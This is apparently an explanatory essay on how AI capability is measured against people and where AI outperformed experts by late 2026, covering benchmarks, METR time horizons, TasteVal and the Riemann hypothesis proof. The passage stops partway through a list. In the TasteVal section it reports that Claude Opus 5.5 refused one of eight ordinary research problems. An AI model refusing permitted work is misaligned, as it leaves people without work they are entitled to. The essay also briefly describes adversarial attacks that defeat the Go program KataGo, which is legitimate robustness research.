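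The reply also weakens the case for limits on computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer, so a limit at that level would not have covered most of them.

### The missing human mark

AI passed people on the loss scale years ago, so human performance on that scale is a poor reference point for measuring superintelligence. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people with language models on ordinary web text. People did consistently worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, both at picking the most likely next token and in perplexity.

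These were small models even in 2022, and nobody would have called them superintelligent. Pachocki describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. Every model in OpenAI's published figures, which begin with GPT-3.5, has therefore probably passed the human level of loss. Later reductions in loss measure how much further AI has moved ahead of people at predicting text, but not how it compares with them at science or negotiation.

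Predicting text may also draw on different strengths from other intellectual work. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that language models may have done better than people in the comparison partly because they can store more general knowledge, and notes that a good predictor of text may still be poor at planning.

We can't place people on the loss scale indirectly, by finding the loss at which models match them on real tasks. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities, so a person whose ability falls between theirs has no clear place on the scale.

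### Whether human scores could anchor the ECI

The ECI is easier to connect with people, because they can take most of the same tests. If a group's average score on a benchmark is *s*, the equation gives the group an implied ECI of

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / α

Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index uses results from a general sample that averaged 64.2% on ARC-AGI. Given the benchmark's difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21, that average implies an ECI of 148.2, just below GPT-5's.

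A different benchmark would give the same people a different ECI. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most adults would score close to zero. They would be above GPT-5 mini on the puzzles and far below it on the mathematics, so no single ECI can fit both results.

Models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, but the tests that are hard for models may not be hard for people. Leaving out the tests that people find easy would make a human score fit better, but would also remove much of the evidence about what AI still does badly.

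ECI is also connected, more loosely, to time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon METR measures. This correspondence makes gains in ECI easier to interpret, but it depends on the tasks METR uses and doesn't help once a system's time horizon is infinite.

A more promising approach is to give people a separate score in each field. Mathematicians could take the tests behind the mathematics index, and software engineers those behind the software index. If they got nearly everything right, the tests would have to be harder, because any sufficiently high ECI could produce a perfect score. Separate scores would turn the single boundary back into a list of boundaries, and someone would again have to decide how many a superintelligence must cross.

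Even within one field, small errors in the human scores would matter. Suppose the median professional has an ECI of 150 and the best human has 160. The AI Futures Project's rule places superintelligence above the best human by twice the gap between the two. If we apply the rule directly to ECI points, the threshold is 160 + 2 × 10 = 180. If the best human is really at 165, the threshold is 165 + 2 × 15 = 195. An error of 5 points in the best human's score would therefore move the threshold by 15 points, which is about a year of progress at the recent rate.

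## Testing systems that outperform every human

The ECI can keep rising only while researchers can find benchmarks that the best models still fail. People write most benchmark questions and supply the answers, so an expert has usually already solved even the hardest ones. A system that could solve every such question would score 100%, and so would a far more capable system. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a system that is always right would score 97%, and a worse system that makes some of the same mistakes could score higher.

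### Saturation and the price of a hard question

A benchmark is saturated when scores on it are so high that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation also comes sooner than it used to. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, whereas Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME problems as soon as they came out.

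Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how a test loses its value. The power of one question to separate the leading models is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

- θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the leading models.
- φ is a function that is largest when θ equals *c* and falls off on both sides, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, separates none of them.
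- *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or models already know the question, for example from training data.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the leading models all answer the same 90 correctly. Only the other ten can separate them. If each model has an even chance on each of those ten, two equally good models will typically score about two points apart through luck alone, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

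Replacing the 90 easy questions is expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because so few people can write the hardest ones. They support this with the platform micro1's data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals, which show a premium for evaluation work that depends on judgement. They also argue that private companies will spend too little on good tests, since most of the benefit goes to others. They propose public funding for pools of secret questions, with open procedures for writing and scoring them.

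Money may not be enough, however. In the model, a question's difficulty depends on its author's ability, so once AI surpasses the best available author, testers cannot buy a useful question at any price. They then need problems whose difficulty is not limited by their author's ability, or a way to test without an answer key.

### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering the primes from the product takes vastly more work. A tester who picks the primes knows the answer without having solved the problem, and can make the problem harder by picking larger primes. However, such a test covers only one small skill.

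Open problems allow a wider range of tests. Nobody knows the answer in advance, but people may be able to recognise a correct one. In mathematics, if the system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that each step follows from the ones before it, and nobody needs to understand the proof as a whole. AI has already passed tests of this kind, for instance by proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

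People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. If a mistake in a definition means that no object satisfies it, every claim about "all such objects" is trivially true, and the checker will accept a worthless proof. Marro and colleagues argue more generally that formal tools help only if someone can verify that the problem was formalized correctly.

Open problems are also a poor measure of capability. A system that solves one has done something no person had done, but perhaps only a handful of people had ever tried. We learn even less from a failure, because the problem may be out of reach of any system. Each problem can serve as a test only once, since later models can learn the published solution. A company can also attempt a thousand problems and announce only the five it solved. Fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every failure would at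 least prevent such selective reporting.

### Contests between systems

When systems compete against each other, the difficulty depends on the opponent, so the test gets harder as the systems improve. This is how Elo ratings in chess and Go can measure systems that are stronger than the best human. Contests could also work for attack and defence in computer security, or for negotiation over a sum of money, where the result is a number and nobody has to judge the performance.

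A contest can show how much stronger one system is than another only if the weaker one sometimes wins or draws. Suppose a new system wins all 100 games against the previous champion. We can be fairly confident that its expected score is at least 97%, a lead of about 600 Elo points. But the true lead could be 600 or 6,000, and more wins would only raise the lower limit. Testers can instead estimate the lead through a chain of intermediate systems, or by handicapping the stronger side until the games are even, for example by giving it a hundredth of the thinking time.

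The result is still relative to the systems that took part. They may share a weakness that none of them exploits. Go programs shared one, and an amateur learned to use it to beat one of the best programs. Most intellectual work also has no opponent. If two systems each write a history of the French Revolution, somebody has to decide which is better.

### Answers that survive criticism

Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for the situation in which people can no longer write hard enough questions, verify the answers, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. They propose critique-resilient benchmarking, which accepts an answer unless a critic can show a specific error in it. People may be unable to verify a 50-page proof, but they can often check whether an alleged counterexample refutes one of its steps.

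The procedure has five steps:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other models look for flaws in both. If the judges uphold any objection, the question is dropped.
3. A second model answers the question.
4. The first model either accepts that answer or points to a particular error.
5. A panel of uninvolved models votes on the alleged error. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide, looking only at the disputed claim.

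The second model wins if its answer survives. A statistical model then uses all the results to estimate each system's strength as an answerer, β, and each question's difficulty, θ. It applies the ECI's equation with a slope of 1, so an answerer whose strength exceeds the question's difficulty by one unit should win 73% of the time. Difficulty depends partly on which model wrote the question, so the method also ranks models by how well they write questions and find errors.

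Marro and colleagues tried this in mathematics with eight models. The rankings stayed stable when the team resampled the data, agreed well with ordinary benchmarks, and remained consistent when weaker models replaced people as the final judges. The last result is the most encouraging for testing superintelligence, because the judges will always be weaker than the systems they judge.

An answer can survive and still be wrong, because if all the models learned the same mistake, none of them will flag it. The rules also let a critic win by showing that an answer is too obscure to verify, so a correct proof that nobody can follow counts as a loss. The method therefore measures both how much a system can solve and how well it explains its answers.

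It also has the same problem as a contest. Each model has to defend an answer to every question it writes, so weaker models will mostly write questions that a much stronger one can easily answer. If the stronger model wins every round, the results put no upper limit on β.

### Checks that need no correct answer

An earlier idea was to look for contradictions in a system's answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr pointed out that we can sometimes prove a system wrong without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing, at least one of those numbers must be wrong, whether or not the bill passes.

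"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested AI models for contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal decisions, and found them in all three. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get better and then worse again. A model deciding on bail granted it to one defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

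The chess result is useful because it exposed errors in a player far stronger than any human. But passing consistency checks is weak evidence of ability. For example, a forecaster can avoid contradictions between a question and its opposite by giving every yes-or-no question a 50% chance, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Consistency checks can therefore show that a system is imperfect, but not how far it surpasses people.

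### Reading the transcripts of saturated tests

Two models that score 100% may have reached their answers in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether the transcripts, the full records of how models solved each task, still show which model is better.

They simulated saturation with past models, counting a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. A judge model compared pairs of transcripts, all of them correct answers to saturated questions. The researchers used its judgments to predict how well newer models would do on the harder questions, which the judge was not shown.

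Across 16 models and four fields (science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity), the average squared error was 0.26, less than a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model equalled the average of the older ones. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave an error of 1.01 and did not reliably beat that assumption, so comparing two transcripts seems to matter.

The method failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges working from the models of late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. It also depends on seeing a model's reasoning, which companies do not always release. Hiding the reasoning more than tripled the error in every field except mathematics.

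The researchers found these failures because they had harder questions to check the predictions against. Above the human level there may be no such questions, and then a badly wrong prediction would look the same as a correct one.

### Research with less and less guidance

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) tests whether AI can carry out a research project by itself. It has 60 projects in 11 scientific fields, from mathematics and astronomy to medicine and robotics. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on it, or more than 500 hours per project, which gives some idea of how much work it now takes to write hard questions.

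Each project comes in four versions with the same goal, data and scoring. B1 gives the full method step by step. B2 only specifies the method. B3 gives just the goal and the data, so the system has to work out the method itself. B4 adds irrelevant information to B3.

| System | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
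| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 62.8 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.0 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Average of 18 systems | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |

The "ultra" and "xhigh" settings differ in how much the model reasons before it answers, and the extra reasoning raised its score on B3 by almost 11 points.

Nearly all of the fall comes between B1 and B2, where removing the detailed steps lowers the average system's score by 21.8 points. Removing the method as well lowers it by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems' main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, rather than choosing one. The fall could also mean that B1 leaves the systems little to work out. Human scientists would probably also do better with complete instructions, so the fall shows a weakness specific to AI only if people lose fewer points under the same conditions.

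Despite its name, the benchmark cannot measure superintelligence. The projects come from scientific sources and the scoring was checked against reference solutions, so a system with full marks has roughly matched what human scientists had already worked out. The same design could measure performance beyond that level if the projects had no known solution but testers could verify the results, for example by measuring the strength of a material. The staged withdrawal of guidance would then show how much of a discovery was the system's own.

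### Difficulty measured in bits

Testers can use algorithmic information theory to produce an unlimited number of questions. They can generate programs automatically and ask a system to continue each program's output, much as in Hernández-Orallo's sequence questions, and can make the questions harder by using longer or slower programs.

Difficulty measured in bits does not depend on how well people do, so the scale does not stop at human performance. But very complex sequences look like random noise, and a system may fail on them because no possible mind could do better with the same data. Superhuman results on such sequences also would not show whether the system was superhuman at medicine.

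### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the most widely quoted attempt to measure AI against human performance. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works, since the AI is usually several times faster than the people.

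When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

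These figures have become less precise as the models have improved. According to Understanding AI, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of its upper limit. In May 2026, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks.

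The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

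A more basic limit is that the test tasks differ from real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledged in its original tasks: a program can score all of them, none involve other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR also rated tasks for "messiness" from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the longer tasks in the first study averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

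Horizons look much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to estimate that AI completes 80% of tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained, probably because real work is messier.

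### Why the horizon becomes infinite

A time horizon is finite only if the AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes one reason this would happen. If a task has *n* steps and the AI has an independent chance ε of a fatal mistake at each step, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 50% horizon is then about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps when ε is 1% and 693 steps when ε is 0.1%. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes can avoid this pattern.

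Suppose a system beats people at tasks of every length. METR's scale consists of tasks that people can finish, given enough time. If people succeed at least half the time at each length and the system always does better, its success rate never falls to 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite. If people fail at more than half of very long projects, the 50% horizon could stay finite even for a superhuman system. But under the AI Futures Project's interpretation, based on when an employer should hire a person instead, the horizon is infinite in either case.

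The measure becomes unstable well before that. Suppose an AI succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *b*.

| *b* | Success on 40-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51% | 58 hours |
| 0.05 | 56% | 3,300 hours |
| 0.01 | 59% | 4 × 10¹⁷ hours |
| 0 | 60% | infinite |

Between the first row and the last, the AI's success rate on week-long tasks rises by only nine percentage points, while its horizon goes from a week and a half to infinity. A jump in the horizon may therefore reflect a modest improvement, and a very small error in *b* would produce an enormous error in the horizon.

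Human baselines would be a problem even if the horizon stayed finite. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. METR would need people to start year-long tasks within eight months to have measured human times for them by then. Otherwise it would have to rely on guesses, as it already does for some tasks. A task that no person can finish has no human time, so the scale could not include a superintelligence's most interesting achievements.

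### The bias towards checkable fields

| Method | Does it need human judges? | Does it have a ceiling? | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that are easy to check | Only to confirm the problem's wording | No, but suitable problems are scarce | Mathematics, programming |
| Contests | Not if the rules decide the winner | The strongest available opponent | Games, security, some bargaining |
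| Critique-resilient benchmarking | Yes, for disputed errors | Questions that other models can set | Mathematics so far |
| Consistency checks | No | Yes, perfect consistency | Forecasting, games, some legal decisions |
| Transcripts of saturated tests | No, a model judges | Unknown | Science, mathematics, programming, cybersecurity |
| Research with less guidance | Not for scoring, but experts build each task | Yes, full marks | 11 scientific fields |
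| Difficulty in bits | No | No | Sequences and other generated problems |
| Time horizon | Rarely, but people must do the tasks first | Yes, the longest task people have done | Mostly software |

In most of the fields in the last column, a computer, a rule or a counterexample can settle whether an answer is right. Suppose a system became far better than any person at both number theory and raising children on the same day. A computer could confirm its skill at number theory within hours, but nothing in the table could confirm its skill at raising children, so the system would be recorded as superhuman only in mathematics.

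Training makes this bias hard to separate from a real difference in ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. The automatic checks that let developers train an ability also let researchers measure it, so AI should improve faster in checkable fields, and people should also notice the improvement there first.

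Some of the unevenness is real, because people can still judge work that is worse than their own. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though they rated the newer models' attempts as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year before. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Human judges could see these failures, but they would find it much harder to recognise success beyond the human level. They might reject a better idea that they did not understand, or accept it without knowing how much better it was.

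In some fields, testers can wait for results instead of judging the work. They can check whether forecasts come true or patients recover. This takes time, and the results are very noisy. Suppose companies' annual growth varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and an AI strategist adds 2 points to it. A trial would need about 1,600 companies with the AI and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testers can't use this method in philosophy, because no event settles its questions. A system could therefore be far better than every philosopher without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

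## Where AI had outperformed experts by late 2026

AI's best results against human experts are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof even if nobody understands it. Results from science, AI research, games and other work show how far its lead extends beyond mathematics.

### Mathematics

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where prime numbers fall on the number line. Alpöge found it in six weeks with the company's model Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

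The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, which guards against having proved a different statement by mistake.

The result is superhuman, since no mathematician had managed it in 167 years of attempts, but a mathematician and a model produced it together. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. The mathematician, Alpöge, started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. That proof used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain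 of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Fields Medalist James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof. Claude had therefore surpassed Alpöge by the end, but nobody knows whether it would have found the starting point alone.

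In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A month later, OpenAI posted solutions to hundreds of other open problems, so AI's success in mathematics extends beyond one or two famous questions.

### Science questions and scientific work

In other sciences, the results depend heavily on the task being tested. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* summarises comparisons from Stanford University's annual report on AI.

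| Test | Best AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 93% | 81.2% (experts) |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | above the average chemist | |
| MMMU (questions with diagrams, charts and tables) | within 0.4 points of the human result | best expert reference |
| PaperArena (research questions about scientific papers) | 38.8% | 83.5% (PhD experts) |
| ClockBench (reading analogue clocks) | 50.1% | 90.1% |

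These results come from models released in 2025 and early 2026, so the low scores are probably out of date. They still show that the same generation of models could score higher than experts on graduate science questions and do worse than ordinary people at telling the time.

The human results are also less certain than they look. The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil* puts the expert baseline on GPQA at around 70%, eleven points lower than the AI Index does. AI leads by 23 points on the first figure and 12 on the second.

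The AI Index cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half used examination-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. Most of this evidence therefore can't show whether AI treats patients better than doctors do.

### Choosing experiments

Research also requires judgement about what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It used eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and training a language model.

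The person or model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, writes the program, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The test ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Because the coding agent does all the programming, the test mostly measures judgement.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

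Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would match an expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17 hours. It refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone lowers the multiplier only to 2.25. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for human attempts.

The comparison favors the experts because it sets the model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt. But only about three experts attempted each problem, and the best of three people drawn at random from a profession is, on average, at its 75th percentile. These experts were probably better than a random draw, but there is no evidence that the best of each three was among the best in the world.

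The models have also improved much faster at reaching the experts' results than at surpassing them. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Jaffe and Sherburn found some weaknesses in the models' research. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human ones, so the test gives no evidence that people are more inventive.

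Real research rarely comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt the problems with the scoring method hidden, so they might have slowed down just as much.

TasteVal also doesn't test the ability to choose problems worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer. Models see 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, while human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. I would not put much weight on this gap, because the researchers discussed their ratings and the models had no such discussion.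 Before discussing them, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

AI models look less impressive as researchers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR compared six AI models with these volunteers. METR estimated that people spend working time worth about $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed. It then gave each model up to $10,000 to improve a version the volunteers had already heavily optimised.

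Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while some older models gained nothing. METR also calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to give better value than the AI. It ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to that of the best experts. It may have done better there than on NanoGPT because TasteVal's problems were new and still had easy improvements left, whereas volunteers had spent almost two years finding NanoGPT's. A model can apparently be nearly as good as experts at starting on a problem but add little to one that experts have worked on for years.

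### Unevenness within one job

AI's abilities can vary as much within a job as between fields. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The kind of work mattered more than its length. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

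| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates by broad category, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

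These figures don't show whether the agents are better than experts. OpenAI's engineers sometimes fail too, so we would need to know how often they succeed at the same tasks in the same time.

The researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate can change even when the agents have not improved. Suppose half the tasks are monitoring and half are writing code to run finished models. The overall success rate is then 52%. If the researchers learn that the agents are better at monitoring and raise its share to 80% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 68%. The rate can also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

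Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports a small survey that is the closest thing to a comparison with people. Of 28 researchers, 27 would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. They rated AI lower as a source of ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

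### Go

The best Go programs are far stronger than any professional, but much weaker players can beat one of them, KataGo. They use a strategy that Tony Wang and colleagues discovered in 2022 with an attacking program. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to remove such weaknesses by training on examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

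### Long tasks and other fields

The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown very quickly on METR's tests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By November the horizon was about a working week.

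This comparison includes little human data on long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. A one-week horizon also means that AI succeeds on half of week-long tasks, so it does not show that AI does a week's work better than an expert.

In July 2025 METR compared horizons across fields. They were an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and programming, but only about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, possibly because the models had poor tools. Those levels are now well out of date, but the gap is still informative because METR found that horizons in most fields were doubling every two to six months. If the horizons in two fields both double every four months, a thirtyfold gap puts one field about 20 months behind the other.

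### Forecasting and persuasion

In late 2025, AI models were close to matching the best human forecasters. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, which asks models and people to predict real events. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, had an average squared error of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. On a straight-line projection, models would match superforecasters in about November 2026.

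Persuasion is a clearer case of AI beating people at a task whose results a computer can't check. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where they weren't equally persuasive. But those debaters were ordinary participants, not professional campaigners or negotiators.

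### The missing denominator

News about AI's achievements mostly covers successes, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. If a company posts 300 solutions to open problems, its system may have tried 500 problems and solved 60%, or tried 30,000 and solved 1%. The solutions are equally correct in both cases, but a system with the lower rate would be much less useful to a mathematician with one particular problem to solve.

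OpenAI acknowledged that its 2025 case studies of GPT-5 in science were "not a systematic sample". Mistaken claims of success can also inflate the record. In October 2025, senior OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved several open problems in mathematics, then deleted their posts after mathematicians pointed out that it had found the solutions in old papers.

It can also be unclear how difficult a solved problem was, because some open problems, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, have received little study. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao confirmed a largely autonomous solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems, but cautioned that many of these problems had never been systematically investigated.

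Human mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts either, so nobody knows what share of open problems an expert solves in a year of trying. To compare success rates fairly, researchers would have to give people and AI the same problems and the same amount of time, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

### Do quick checks predict where AI leads?

A common explanation of this record is that AI overtakes people on tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, because developers can train models on such tasks automatically. The table below sorts the cases by whether a computer can quickly check the answer. It also includes METR's test of grading philosophical arguments and the March launch results for ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles.

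| Case | Compared with | Quick automatic check? | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | all mathematicians who had tried | yes | AI, with human guidance |
| Go | professionals | yes | AI, except against some unusual attacks |
| Graduate science questions | experts | yes | AI |
| Designing AI experiments | best of about three experts per problem | yes | AI |
| NanoGPT speedrun | regular contributors | yes | AI on small budgets, people on large ones |
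| Research questions about papers | PhD experts | yes | people |
| Interactive puzzles | a general sample | yes | people |
| Reading clocks | ordinary people | yes | people |
| Forecasting | superforecasters | no | people, narrowly, in October 2025 |
| Persuasion | ordinary participants | no | AI |
| Judging research proposals | safety researchers | no | people, on weak evidence |
| Grading philosophical arguments | people | no | people |

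AI led in four of the eight cases where results could be checked quickly and in one of the four where they could not. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance, since the cases were few and not chosen at random. A quick check is not enough for AI to lead, as models did badly on a clock-reading test that a computer can mark instantly.

OpenAI's success rates fit the explanation even less well. Engineers can test automatically whether code for running models works, yet the agents succeeded at writing it only 25% of the time. They did far better at answering technical questions, even though a person usually has to judge the answers. Perhaps the code has to fit into a large existing system, so one mistake ruins the whole task, while a mostly correct answer can still be useful.

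Other features of the tasks seem to matter at least as much. People led in three of the cases with quick checks, and those involve images, unfamiliar rules that the player has to discover, or research that goes beyond answering a self-contained question. In most of the cases where AI led, the task was written in text or another precise notation and had a clearly stated goal.

A simple count of AI's wins would also be misleading, because the human competitors varied widely in skill. AI surpassed the best people in the world only in mathematics and Go. It beat small groups of experts at designing experiments and ordinary participants at persuasion, so it may not outperform the best people in those two areas.

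## Whether superintelligence will be narrow or general

Some researchers expect AI's abilities to stay uneven for decades, far beyond people's in some fields and mediocre in others. Others expect its strength in a few fields to spread quickly to the rest.

### The case for lasting concentration

The argument that AI's superhuman abilities will stay concentrated in a few fields has four premises:

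1. Training improves the abilities that developers can score.
2. Skill gained in those fields transfers weakly to others.
3. Specialised systems beat general ones at equal cost.
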